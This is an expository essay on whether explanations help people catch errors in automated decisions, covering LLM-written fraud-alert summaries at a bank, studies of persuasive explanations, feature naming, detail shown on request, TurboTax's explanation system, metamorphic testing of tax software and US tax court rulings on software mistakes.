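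Nobody has shown that these changes would help fraud analysts, but Chen and Talwalkar report an encouraging result from another task, matching research papers with suitable reviewers. Common explanation methods made participants more confident but worsened their choices. A display that highlighted similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile, without using the model, led to better choices than the model's score alone or the explanations. The participants stood in for the conference organizers who normally do this work, so the result still needs testing with professionals.

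Police analysts who use AI to link crimes behave much as the fraud analysts' requests would suggest. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) examines software that helps them decide whether the same person committed several crimes. The analysts often checked the software's suggestions with their traditional method, a table that compares the offender's behaviour in each case. The researchers recommend building such tables into the software.

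### Fraud research since 2025

Recent research on fraud tools has focused on language models, and little of it measures what analysts decide. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviews 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. Only three included evidence from people who use or review the output, and none reported whether the model's probabilities were well calibrated. Gabani notes that little published work covers how banks score card payments, partly because companies do not want to help criminals by revealing how their systems work.

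Studies that involve people often measure something other than whether they catch errors. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection*, vary a model's accuracy and whether it provides explanations, and measure trust. Two projects on money laundering had software write summaries or reports for investigators. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) includes comments from three analysts and figures for the yield of its alerts, and *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) had six investigators rate the drafts.

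The closest recent experiment to measure detection involved companies exaggerating their use of AI, not card fraud. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) tested software that looks for such exaggeration. Fourteen analysts from two securities regulators reviewed cases with their usual tools, and some also received a report from the software setting out the evidence. Those with the reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the misleading cases and finished 43.1% faster, without wrongly accusing significantly more companies. They most valued evidence about individual claims instead of a verdict on a whole document.

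This result is far better than any explanation achieved with the fraud analysts, perhaps because a regulator can check each claim against what the company has published. But the experiment was small, and the description of its groups is unclear. The share of analysts with reports who found them useful is given as 92.9%, which equals 13 out of 14, but only some of the 14 were supposed to receive reports. As in the study of anaesthetists, no group saw the software's verdict without the evidence, so the verdict alone might have produced much of the improvement.

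## Plain-language summaries and detail shown on request

The fraud analysts in those experiments saw the reasons as a list of six features. A language model can turn such a list into a paragraph, and the Singapore bank OCBC now uses one to help its staff find money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. OCBC's analysts liked the paragraphs, but the bank has not tested whether they notice when a paragraph, or the score behind it, is wrong. Other designers keep the first screen simple and let people ask for more detail. This works for people who ask, but they have little reason to ask when a wrong answer sounds confident.

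### From a score to a paragraph

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes OCBC's system. Its model combines many decision trees and uses 280 features of each customer, such as how many accounts they hold and how much money has recently come in. It scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but the analysts can investigate only about 100, so the system alerts them only to cases that score above 0.8.

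SHAP then divides each score among the features. The software keeps the ten features with the largest contributions and sends them to GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that the bank runs on its own hardware to keep customer data inside the bank. The model receives each feature's name, meaning, value and contribution, along with typical and high values for comparison. Its instructions are to act as a financial crime analyst, identify red flags that explain the score, use plain language and mention only the ten features.

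In an earlier version, analysts saw a chart of the contributions. They said that it took a long time to read and that they had to know how the bank defined each feature. The researchers give this example of what changed:

| Feature and attribution | Sentence that replaced it |
|---|---|
| txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum: SHAP = +0.34 | "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline" |

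The feature compares the money that came in over the past 7 days with the money that came in over the past 180. Its contribution, +0.34, is in log-odds, a scale on which SHAP's contributions add up. Adding 0.34 multiplies the odds that the customer is a mule by *e*^0.34, or about 1.4. If the other features put the probability at 75%, this one raises it to about 81%, which is enough to trigger an alert. If they put it at 97%, it adds less than one point. (The bank also adjusts the final probabilities, which this calculation ignores.)

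The sentence is much easier to read, but the analyst can't tell from it whether the spike decided the case or hardly mattered. It also leaves out the amounts. A student who usually receives $100 a month and sells a laptop for $1,000 has the same ratio as a business that usually receives $10,000 a month and suddenly takes in $100,000.

The paragraph may also omit evidence in the customer's favour, including any of the ten features that lowered the score, because the instructions ask only for red flags. The software replaces missing numbers with zero on the assumption that no record means no activity, so the paragraph could describe a busy account as quiet if some records failed to arrive. A zero in place of the real value also caused the faulty scores in Allegheny County.

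The paper includes two summaries that the system wrote for real alerts, and each contains a doubtful statement. One says that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that someone may be misusing established accounts. The model's most influential feature is the customer's age, so the 32 years may be the customer's age, not the account's. The other summary lists a "relatively low total transaction value" as a sign of mule activity, although the researchers' analysis shows that low activity usually lowers the model's score. This customer may have been an exception, but an analyst could not tell from the summary. Analysts confirmed that both customers were mules, so a correct alert can come with a questionable reason.

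### What the praise for summaries measures

After the system had been in use for a month, OCBC's three analysts said the paragraphs helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible and drew their attention to warning signs they did not normally monitor. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. These figures compare the old rules with the whole new system, so they do not show what the paragraphs contributed.

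They also cannot reveal mistakes that analysts accept. An alert counts as correct when an analyst confirms it, so if a persuasive paragraph led an analyst to confirm an alert about an innocent customer, the 89% would go up. The bank also uses confirmed cases to retrain the model, which could learn to repeat the mistake.

The bank's researchers argue for summaries by citing a result that more than 90% of non-experts found them convincing. In one place they attribute this result to Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, but all 20 participants in that study were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. The participants rated written explanations higher than charts for being understandable, satisfying, convincing and easy to communicate, but the difference in trust was not significant.

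In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) showed 66 lay people summaries of a model's predictions, and the readers found the summary a convincing interpretation in 93.2% of cases. Some of the predictions were wrong, but at least in the published example, readers did not have to judge this because they were told that the prediction was correct. When 36 data scientists judged summaries with the SHAP values beside them, they found 77.8% convincing. They may have been less convinced because they could compare the text with the numbers, or because they knew more about models.

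Another survey by Martens and colleagues suggests that an explanation can convince people without containing any information about the model it describes. The survey used images that a classifier had mislabeled, such as a lighthouse labeled "missile". Blurring a cloud in that image changed the label, so the cloud had evidently affected the classifier. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4 about the cloud, it wrote that the cloud might resemble a missile's trail. Without that information, it attributed the label to the lighthouse's long shape.

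Participants first wrote their own explanation for each image, then compared it with GPT-4's. They found GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases when GPT-4 was given what had changed the classifier's answer, and in 66.8% when it was not, a difference of only about nine points. Participants spent an average of 68 seconds writing an explanation but only 5 seconds judging one, which leaves little time for checking.

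### Whether readers notice a wrong prediction

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions instead of opinions. In the study, 320 people recruited online judged whether students would pass a course or whether people's incomes were above a certain level. Everyone saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. A quarter saw nothing else. The others also read GPT-4o's explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

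The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03). With an explanation, people relied on GPT-4o more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they made fewer mistaken overrides but also caught fewer errors. The more persuasive explanations may also have made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones, though Marusich and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis and treat it as tentative.

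This is the most direct evidence on whether written explanations help people catch errors, but the study's conditions differ from OCBC's. The participants had only a table, while OCBC's analysts can look up a customer's transactions. GPT-4o also explained its own predictions, whereas OCBC's language model describes a separate model's score. The result still gives the bank a reason to test its summaries on alerts that turned out to be wrong.

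None of these studies tested whether readers would find an error deliberately placed in a summary. The closest evidence is the placebo experiment in the previous section, in which a text about the wrong case seemed to raise people's confidence about as much as a text about the right one.

### How researchers check a summary

*How good is my story?* (2024) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's workings) from its plausibility (how convincing it is). Parts of a summary are easy to check for faithfulness. To check a claim that a spike in inflows raised the score, for example, a person or a program can look for that feature in the SHAP results and see whether its contribution was positive.

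The reasons a language model adds are harder to check. According to *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a narrative differs from a plain description by linking the features to the decision through cause and effect. SHAP provides no such causes, so it can confirm that the number of accounts raised a score, but not that the customer opened them to hide money. *How good is my story?* explores measures for these added assumptions, including perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text, though a predictable reason can still be false.

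Plain-language summaries can get even simple facts wrong. In an example that Martens and colleagues published, the summary describes a loan applicant as living in his own house, but the data list him as a renter. A loan officer who had the application could spot the error immediately, but one who saw only the summary would have no reason to doubt it.

Some developers use a second language model to check the first one's summaries. Marusich and colleagues describe Explingo, a 2024 system by Zytek and others in which one language model writes summaries of SHAP results and another grades them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. OCBC's researchers cite Explingo as evidence that users prefer written summaries to SHAP charts.

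OCBC had human evaluators score summaries by three language models from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. GPT-OSS-120B scored 4.20 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.65 and 2.55 for the others, but only 2.90 for completeness. All three sometimes exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misinterpreted the ratio of money coming in to money going out. The bank responded with stricter instructions and periodic human review.

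The evaluators looked at only 20 alerts, all for confirmed mules, so the test could not show how the summaries read when an alert is wrong. One criterion also gave higher marks to summaries that matched the data to a recognized pattern of mule behaviour, so a summary could earn a high mark by making an innocent customer look like a mule. Even a perfectly faithful summary would not solve this problem, because it would accurately report the reasons for a mistaken score.

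### Renaming and combining features

Summaries also depend on how designers name the features. *The Need for Interpretable Features*, by Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), draws on five projects, including the work with Colorado child-protection workers. They found that most of the workers' confusion came from the features rather than from the type of model or explanation. For example, one feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE", while the workers preferred a statement such as "the child has no siblings".

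Zytek and colleagues propose a taxonomy of qualities that a feature may need, depending on who uses it. These are the ones that matter most for checking an output:

| Quality | What it means for the user |
|---|---|
| Readable | The name uses words the user knows, not codes |
| Human-worded | The wording is how the user would naturally put it |
| Understandable | The feature refers to something real that the user can reason about |
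| Meaningful | The user has reason to think it is related to the outcome |
| Trackable | The user can trace the value to the original data |
| Simulatable | The user knows enough to recalculate the value |

"Test grade over time" is trackable because it clearly comes from a student's grades, but it is not simulatable because it could mean the slope of a trend or the difference between the latest grade and the average. OCBC's natural-sounding phrase "sudden spike in inflows" has the same weakness, since an analyst could not recalculate it without knowing which periods the model compared.

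Renaming a feature is harmless if the reader can still recover the original value. "Gender: male" contains the same information as "gender is male: TRUE" and is quicker to read. Grouping values loses some information but can be worth it. The child-protection workers often referred to age groups such as "infant" and "toddler", which matched how they already thought about children. Equal-width groups, which developers often use to improve a model's performance, might have put a baby and a three-year-old together.

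Combining several features is riskier. Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse, because screeners had too much data to read. But if the model gives the three kinds different weights, the total hides this. They also warn that a developer could deliberately conceal a feature. In their example, a model raises the predicted risk of reoffending for Black defendants, and the developer includes race in a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors". If race adds 8 points to someone's score and income subtracts 7, the screen would show "socioeconomic factors: +1", which is correct but makes race look unimportant.

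A better design lets users see the original data. In other projects by Zytek and colleagues, security analysts found the original network logs more useful than the features computed from them, and surgeons often preferred a patient's pulse signal to its average. For a money-mule alert, the summary could state how much money came in during the past week and the past six months, with a link to the payments. If a value was missing, the summary could say so instead of reporting zero. The researchers based these recommendations on their work with users and did not test whether following them helps people catch errors.

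### A simple view with a button for more

Springer and Whittaker call for progressive disclosure, showing a simple view first and adding detail when the user asks for it. Their mood-rating program, the E-meter, used a linear model with weights for 600 words, and its ratings were off by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

In their first study, 74 people each wrote about two emotional experiences. One version of the program showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. After trying both, participants were evenly split, 37 to 37, on which version they preferred, so their early optimism about the coloured words had not lasted. Thirteen complained of distraction, although a standard questionnaire showed no difference in workload between the versions.

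Some people preferred the gauge because they misunderstood it. Both versions used the same model, which looked only at individual words, but nearly a quarter of those who chose the gauge, about nine people, thought it considered the context of their writing. The coloured words made the model's limitation easier to see. One participant had written "isolated" to express their most negative thought and saw that the program had marked the word as unimportant, an error the gauge alone would not have shown.

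Detail also caused false alarms. In a second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students and had usable recordings of ten. Several were puzzled that the program treated "I" as slightly negative, although earlier research had found that people in a low mood use the word more. Others expected the gauge to reflect the number of green and red words, but a single strongly negative word could outweigh several positive ones. The researchers say designers could leave out features that create mistaken beliefs if they could identify them. However, a feature that looks odd may be a real fault, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia model, so hiding surprising features would hide some real errors from users.

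Half of the students saw the coloured words only after finishing their text and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One then tried to press it again, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". This led Springer and Whittaker to propose showing detail in layers, starting with a sentence about the method, then the most influential words, then the other words, and finally information about the model and its training data. They did not test this design. Pressing the button was part of the study's procedure, so the interviews cannot show how many people would have pressed it on their own.

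### Letting people change the inputs

Users can also learn about a model by changing its inputs and watching the result. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this with a model that sorted applicants to a US graduate program into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". They created the applicants' profiles from a university's published statistics and trained the model on decisions that two of the researchers made.

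In one study, 199 people recruited online each used one of five randomly assigned screens. Two screens were interactive and let participants change an applicant's test scores or grades. Two were static and let them browse a fixed set of applicants. One screen of each kind was "white-box", with a bar chart of how the applicant's attributes added up to the decision, while the other was "black-box" and showed only the attributes and the decision. The fifth screen showed only a list of the attributes.

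Participants then answered 12 questions about how the model would behave. Some concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, because people could otherwise have guessed that higher grades help an applicant without learning anything about the model.

| Screen | Average correct answers out of 12 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 min |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.9 min |
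| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 7.5 min |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 10.0 min |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 11.9 min |

On average, interactive screens led to about two more correct answers than static ones and took 4.75 minutes longer. The bar chart led to about one more correct answer, without a significant increase in time. Cheng and colleagues write that all four screens improved on the plain list, but their figures show no significant gain for the static black-box screen. None of the screens changed people's trust in the model. People who saw the bar chart answered more questions correctly but did not feel that they understood the model better.

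The benefit is real, but the best group still got more than a third of the answers wrong, despite a bonus for correct ones. The questions also tested whether people could predict the model's output, not whether they could tell when it was wrong. In the apartment-price experiments, the people who predicted the model's output best still missed a glaring mistake.

The extra time would be hard to find in some jobs. The minutes in the table cover the whole task, so an employee might spend them once in training instead of on every case. But someone who wants to know why a particular score looks odd has to experiment with that case. The child-protection workers who tested the Sibyl displays had a tool for this but seldom found it helpful.

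### Who opens the details

Showing detail on request is meant to spare most people clutter while giving curious users what they need. But the details only help users catch errors if they open them when the output is wrong. *Surfacing AI Explainability in Enterprise Product Visual Design* (Tandon and Wang, 2023) offers some evidence on who opens them. Tandon and Wang studied a business dashboard that predicts which customers are likely to leave a company and is used by marketers, business analysts and data specialists.

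The original dashboard rated the model with a letter grade, an "A" in a green circle. Of the 15 people who tested it, four took the grade to mean that the model made no errors. The researchers replaced the letter with a numerical score and a coloured gauge. They also added two links, one to details about the model's history and performance and the other to details about the customers' risk of leaving.

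Of the 21 people who tried the new versions, seven opened the details about the model's performance. Only two opened the details about customers' risk in one version of the chart, although the researchers had encouraged everyone to click around. Tandon and Wang suggest that the chart was clear enough without these details. That may be true, but people would probably have clicked no more often if the chart had clearly shown wrong predictions.

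Opening the details did not necessarily make people more critical. People may use extra detail to reassure themselves instead of looking for faults. One marketer who read about the model's performance said, "now I know I can trust it." All 21 participants said they trusted the data, partly because the accuracy score was high. The study had no wrong predictions for them to find, so it cannot show whether their trust was misplaced.

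A simple calculation shows why the decision to look matters so much:

share of errors caught through the details = share of wrong outputs for which people open them × share of those in which they then spot the error

If people open the details for 10% of wrong outputs and find the error in 60% of those, they catch 6% of errors this way. Even if the details page made every error obvious, this would rise only to 10%. People will catch more only if the first screen gives them a reason to open the details.

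According to Springer and Whittaker, people usually rely on simple ideas about how a system works and think harder when something surprises them. The writers in their study could be surprised because they knew their own mood. An OCBC analyst reading about an unfamiliar customer has no such knowledge to check the score against. She sees a high score and a paragraph of red flags that the language model wrote to explain it, so the two agree, and the paragraph may look right even if the score is wrong.

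Detail on request therefore reduces clutter but does not solve the problem of confident mistakes. Software could show the details automatically when a value is missing or strong evidence contradicts the summary, much as the red message appeared in the apartment experiment. The first screen could also include one fact that the analyst can check, such as the amount received last week. OCBC could test each change by including some high-scoring customers it has already cleared in the analysts' weekly alerts, then recording how often the analysts look at the payments and reject the alert.

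## Tax software that hides the calculation

Someone who files a tax return with software may see little more than the size of the refund. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 72 million Americans prepared their taxes without a professional in 2020. Many used programs that ask questions in everyday language and turn the answers into a finished return.

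Tax software calculates a refund by applying fixed rules to a person's entries, so two people with the same entries get the same result. A fraud score, by contrast, is a prediction from a model that has learned from past cases. When a tax result is wrong, the taxpayer may have typed a wrong figure or misread a question, or the software may have applied an incorrectly written rule or omitted a relevant question. Taxpayers may find their own mistakes but are very unlikely to find the software's.

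### From questions to a finished return

Intuit's TurboTax, one of the most widely used tax programs, processed 44 million returns for the 2023 tax year, according to *How Intuit uses LLMs to explain taxes to millions of taxpayers* (Singh, 2025). *Tax Knowledge Graph for a Smarter and More Personalized TurboTax*, by Intuit engineers Yu, McCluskey and Mukherjee (2020), describes how the program works. Older tax programs stored the rules as one long sequence of instructions and had to recalculate the whole return whenever an entry changed. Intuit's newer Tax Knowledge Engine stores the rules as two networks.

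The calc graph contains tens of thousands of small calculations, each of which takes figures from some lines of a tax form and produces the figure for another. For example, one subtracts line 16 from line 19 to get line 20. Tax experts choose a pattern for each line, such as adding or subtracting, and fill in the line numbers.

The software uses the completeness graph to determine whether someone qualifies for a benefit and which questions it still needs to ask. Mukherjee's slides, *Intuit Tax Knowledge Engine*, give an example with seven yes-or-no questions, A to G. Someone who has answered yes to A and C can qualify only by answering yes to B, or no to B and yes to D. The software therefore asks B, asks D only if the answer to B is no, and never shows E, F or G.

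This saves time, but a taxpayer who wrongly answers yes to A will not see E, F and G, the relevant questions, which might have revealed the misunderstanding.

Although the finished engine follows fixed rules, machine learning helps to build them. Yu and colleagues say that translating tax forms into rules by hand is often error-prone, so they developed software that reads the forms and drafts the calculations with little human supervision. It produced 5,496 of the 7,590 calculation fields on Canadian income tax forms, or 72%. If it misread a form and no one noticed, the mistake would become a fixed rule for every customer. Intuit's patent *System and method for generating explanations for tax calculations* also describes using statistics about other taxpayers to choose questions, though these statistics would not change the arithmetic. For instance, the software might ask a teacher about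 a type of retirement account that many teachers have.

### One credit, from question to explanation

The Earned Income Tax Credit lowers the tax of workers with low and moderate incomes. Wang (2019), in *Intuit’s AI-Powered Tax Knowledge Engine Boosts Filers’ Confidence*, lists the factors that determine whether someone gets it and how much: filing status, total income, family size and investment income. These factors affect one another, and family size depends in turn on how many children qualify. A taxpayer enters her dependents, and the software works out which of them count toward the credit.

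Take the earlier example of a taxpayer whose software missed a $500 credit. Suppose, with invented and much simplified rules, that the credit for one child is $1,500 and shrinks by 20 cents for every dollar of income above $20,000. Her income is $25,000, so the calc graph should produce:

credit = $1,500 − 0.20 × ($25,000 − $20,000) = $500

TurboTax's ExplainWhy feature explains a result by working backwards through the calculations that produced it. According to Intuit's patent, each type of calculation has a ready-made explanation, which the software combines with the taxpayer's figures. A taxpayer might read that her credit is $500 because her income of $25,000 is above the level at which the credit starts to shrink. If she asks for more, the software goes back one step and explains where the $25,000 came from, perhaps $24,800 in wages and $200 in interest.

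Mukherjee's slides include a worked example, though for a penalty instead of a credit. A customer asks why she owes $95 under the Affordable Care Act, which penalized people for going without health insurance. The answer is three linked statements, and she can check some parts of them much more easily than others.

| What the explanation tells her | What she can check herself | What she would have to look up |
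|---|---|---|
| She owes the penalty because she had a gap in her insurance and no exemption | Whether she was insured | Which exemptions exist |
| 1% of her taxable income of $5,000 is $50 | The arithmetic, and the wages behind the $5,000 | Whether the rate is 1% |
| $50 is $45 less than the minimum penalty of $95 | The subtraction | Whether the minimum is $95 |

The same system produces the explanation and the numbers on the form, so Mukherjee describes the numbers as a by-product of the explanation. ExplainWhy therefore retraces the steps the software actually took, unlike a post-hoc method such as SHAP, so its explanations should be faithful.

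If tax software applies a wrong rule, an accurate explanation of its calculation will also misstate the law. Suppose a tax expert enters the rate for reducing a taxpayer's credit as 25 cents instead of 20. The software will calculate a credit of $250 and display an explanation that the credit was reduced by $1,250 because of her income. Her income and the arithmetic are correct, so nothing on the screen looks odd. To find the error, she would have to compare the rate with a source outside the software.

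Even a correct explanation may leave out the step that contains the error. The patent allows the software to give less skilled users only a summary and others more detail. The claims on USPTO.report also cover further explanations that customers get by upgrading or paying. A patent shows what a company wanted to protect, not necessarily what it sells, so this does not prove that TurboTax charges for explanations. If it did, customers would have to pay for details that could help them find the software's mistakes.

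### Mistakes that a taxpayer could find

People miss some errors that are plainly visible on the finished return. Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen* describes a couple, the Busches, who entered the $21,201.25 they had paid in mortgage interest. The software dropped the decimal point and recorded a deduction of $2,120,125, and the couple did not notice. Anyone who knew roughly what they paid on their mortgage could have spotted the error without knowing tax law.

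A missing number is probably harder to spot than an absurd one. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (Armen, 2011), a Tax Court judge describes a patent attorney whose wife had received interest from her late mother's estate. The couple had never seen the form that reported it, so he bought a more advanced version of his tax software. He entered the name and tax number of the trust that paid the interest, but made an error that kept the amount off the return. He reviewed the return and ran the software's verification features but did not find the error.

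Olsen had the correct figure on paper, knew he was dealing with something unfamiliar, and checked the return. The error went unnoticed because neither he nor the software compared the form with the finished return. A message such as "You entered a trust but no income from it" might have helped him catch it by showing him exactly where to look. General advice to review the return would not have helped, since he had already done that.

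Errors are even harder to catch when the user misunderstands a question. A taxpayer whose child spends half the week with another parent may think she is answering honestly when asked who lives in her home. The return will be consistent with her answer, so she can find the mistake only if she learns that the words have a different meaning in tax law.

### Mistakes that the software hides

A wrongly written rule can look normal even to the people who publish it. Yu, McCluskey and Mukherjee illustrate the completeness graph with a benefit for Californians who are "older than 18". *Intuit Tax Knowledge Engine*, their blog post about the same engine, gives the condition as "18 or older". An 18-year-old qualifies only under the second version. This was only an illustration, but the same mistake in a real rule would affect everyone of that age, and the finished return would not show it.

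Questions that never appear are even harder to notice. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues describe how Nina Olson, the US National Taxpayer Advocate, studied free tax programs for the 2005 tax year using four invented taxpayers, some of whom qualified for special relief for Hurricane Katrina victims. Several programs never mentioned the relief, so a real taxpayer in that position would have missed it unless she had heard about it elsewhere.

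ExplainWhy could help with part of this problem. Intuit (2024) says its software can explain, for example, why someone did not qualify for a child tax credit. But a customer has to know that a credit exists before she wonders why she did not get it.

*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxSlayer, a commercial tax program, blocked eligible people from claiming health insurance credits. Users who knew they were eligible would at least have noticed this error, because the software didn't let them claim the credits.

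### Figures that the software fills in

Taxpayers type only some of the figures themselves. Intuit's patent describes importing figures from last year's return, a photograph of a wage statement or a bank's website, and some tax authorities send people prefilled returns. This prevents typing errors like Olsen's, but it also means that people only have to accept numbers they would once have copied from a document.

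People correct a wrong prefilled figure only if they notice it and want to correct it. Suppose half of all taxpayers notice a wrong figure, whether it raises or lowers their tax. If everyone who notices corrects an error that raises their tax, but only half of them correct one that lowers it, then 50% of the errors that raise tax and 25% of those that lower it are corrected. The difference comes entirely from honesty, although it looks like a difference in attention. Experiments with prefilled returns therefore need errors in both directions, and a low correction rate for errors that lower tax does not show that people failed to see them.

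Customers probably also pay closer attention when a result disappoints them. Wang writes that they feel "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" when they expect the Earned Income Tax Credit and don't get it, or get less than they expected. Intuit's other examples of things customers want explained include a refund that is lower than last year's and a balance due. A customer whose refund is too large has less reason to ask for an explanation, even though the tax authority may later reclaim the money.

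### Testing software when nobody knows the right answer

Developers could catch hidden errors before taxpayers see them, but tax software is hard to test. A tester who invents a taxpayer with three jobs, a disabled spouse and a child at college does not know the correct refund. Calculating it takes an expert in tax law, and paying one to do this thousands of times is too expensive. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any reliable way to decide whether an output is correct.

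Metamorphic testing can find errors in tax software without anyone working out the correct refund, because it compares two results. For example, US law gives blind people a larger deduction. If two taxpayers are identical except that one is blind, and the software gives the blind one a smaller refund, the software is wrong.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues wrote 16 such rules, called metamorphic relations, with the help of tax experts. They then tested OpenTaxSolver, a free program whose code anyone can read. Four of the relations concern the Earned Income Tax Credit, and two of these cover people who could not claim it for 2020. That year's rules excluded married people who filed separately and couples who filed jointly with an income above $56,844. For such a couple, the relation is:

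if *x* and *y* differ only in the credit they claim, then refund(*x*) = refund(*y*)

If a couple claims a credit they aren't entitled to, their refund should not change. The testing tool, TenForty, generates a random taxpayer and a second who differs only in the claimed credit, runs both through the software and compares the refunds. It counts a difference of more than $1 as a failure, and when it finds a large one, it searches similar cases for larger ones.

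| Taxpayers who should not get the credit | Test cases in 15 minutes | Result for the 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Married, filing separately | More than 19,000 | Failed in most cases |
| Married, filing jointly, income above $56,844 | More than 18,000 | Failed in every case |

OpenTaxSolver did not properly check the income limit or the filing status. A couple with an income of $80,000 who mistakenly entered the credit would have received a larger refund, with no reason from the program to doubt it. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed both tests, so people who had used the program safely for years had no warning either.

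TenForty also sorts the passed and failed cases with a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no conditions, to help explain when a fault appears. For people filing separately, the tree showed that the software behaved correctly when income was below $16,720 and the refund was below $80. Developers can use such conditions to find the faulty code.

A change in the law allowed people filing separately to claim the credit for 2021. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues report that, as a result, the program behaved as expected on one test, although no one had corrected it. A user could not have told whether the program had been fixed or the law had changed to match its behavior.

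### What these tests can miss

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. TenForty starts from a given taxpayer and looks for 90 passes in a row. If 5% of the comparisons would fail, the software would pass all 90 only about 1% of the time, so the tool is good at finding common faults. But if a fault affects one comparison in a thousand, the software has a 91% chance of passing all 90.

A comparison between two people can also miss an error that affects both. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues give the example of a single person with an income of $20,000, who pays 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the remaining $8,400, for a total tax of $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on the full amount would calculate $2,400, but it would still pass a test that checks whether people with higher incomes owe at least as much tax.

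Their solution is to compare how quickly the tax rises at different incomes, but the formula they print would not catch the faulty program. It requires two rates of increase to differ by less than 0.12. The faulty program charges a flat tax, so its rates differ by zero and it passes. Another of their tests would catch the fault by checking whether the rate changes at the boundary between tax brackets. The tax should rise by $500 between $5,000 and $10,000 of income and by $600 between $15,000 and $20,000, but the faulty program adds $600 both times.

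The comparison of blind and sighted taxpayers has the same weakness. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues, 2025) describes using language models to update tax software for a new year. One version risked counting the deduction for blindness twice. A blind taxpayer would then pay too little, but she would still do at least as well as a sighted one, so the program would pass the comparison. The faulty code also scored 0.972 for similarity to reference code, close to the 0.977 scored by a correct version.

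Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues expect their method to extend to commercial software, where a company or regulator would be better placed to use it than a taxpayer. But a taxpayer can try a crude version by temporarily adding a second young child to her return. If the refund falls, or stays the same when a credit should depend on the number of children, she has reason to look further. She does not need to know the correct refund, only have some idea of whether it should rise or fall.

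### When the official guidance is too simple

Tax software can follow official guidance exactly and still mislead people, because the guidance may already simplify the law. The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky call this problem "simplexity" and argue that official plain-language guidance can present complex or unsettled law as simple and clear. A reader then cannot tell when a sentence in a government booklet leaves out an exception or takes the tax authority's side on a disputed point.

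Most people need tax guidance they can read. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues report that the tax statutes run to over 2,600 pages, or nearly 9,000 with the accompanying regulations and rulings. The rules also constantly refer to one another. A taxpayer with one job and two children would gain nothing from a booklet that set out every dispute over the rules, and might give up on claiming a credit she was clearly entitled to.

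This is a good argument for short guidance, but it does not justify hiding that a point is uncertain. A booklet could give the usual answer and add a sentence saying that people in certain situations may be treated differently, so that those people would know they need advice.

Tax software makes the problem worse because it simplifies the guidance again. A booklet can qualify a rule with "generally", but a yes-or-no question leaves no room for that, and the software has to turn either answer into a definite amount. The metamorphic tests by Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues would not catch an oversimplification copied from a document of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, because they took the tests' relations from such documents. ExplainWhy would repeat the oversimplification too, since Intuit also builds its rules from official forms and instructions.

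### Who pays for a mistake

In the United States, someone who claims too large a tax credit usually has to repay the excess, whoever made the mistake. The IRS can also impose a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax if the error is large enough, and most of the court cases about software concern this penalty. Taxpayers can avoid it if they had reasonable cause for the error and acted in good faith.

Taxpayers who blame software for their errors rarely succeed in court. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court wrote that tax software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it", and it has quoted the line ever since. TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects “Geithner Defense”* (2010) reports a case in which the court found that no flaw in TurboTax had caused the taxpayers' errors, and upheld the penalties. In *Morales v. Comm'r*, a couple blamed TurboTax for a homebuyer credit they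 should not have claimed, and the Tax Court said that misusing software, even by accident, is no defence. The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software* describes another taxpayer who failed with the same argument.

Olsen was an exception after what *Isolated Transcription Errors and Tax Preparation Software* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2012) calls a line of consistent defeats for taxpayers. The IRS wanted a penalty of $1,859 on top of $9,297 in tax. Judge Armen lifted the penalty because Olsen had made a single copying error, bought better software for the unfamiliar form and reviewed his return. Armen stressed that the facts were unique, and the law does not allow other courts to treat the decision as a precedent.

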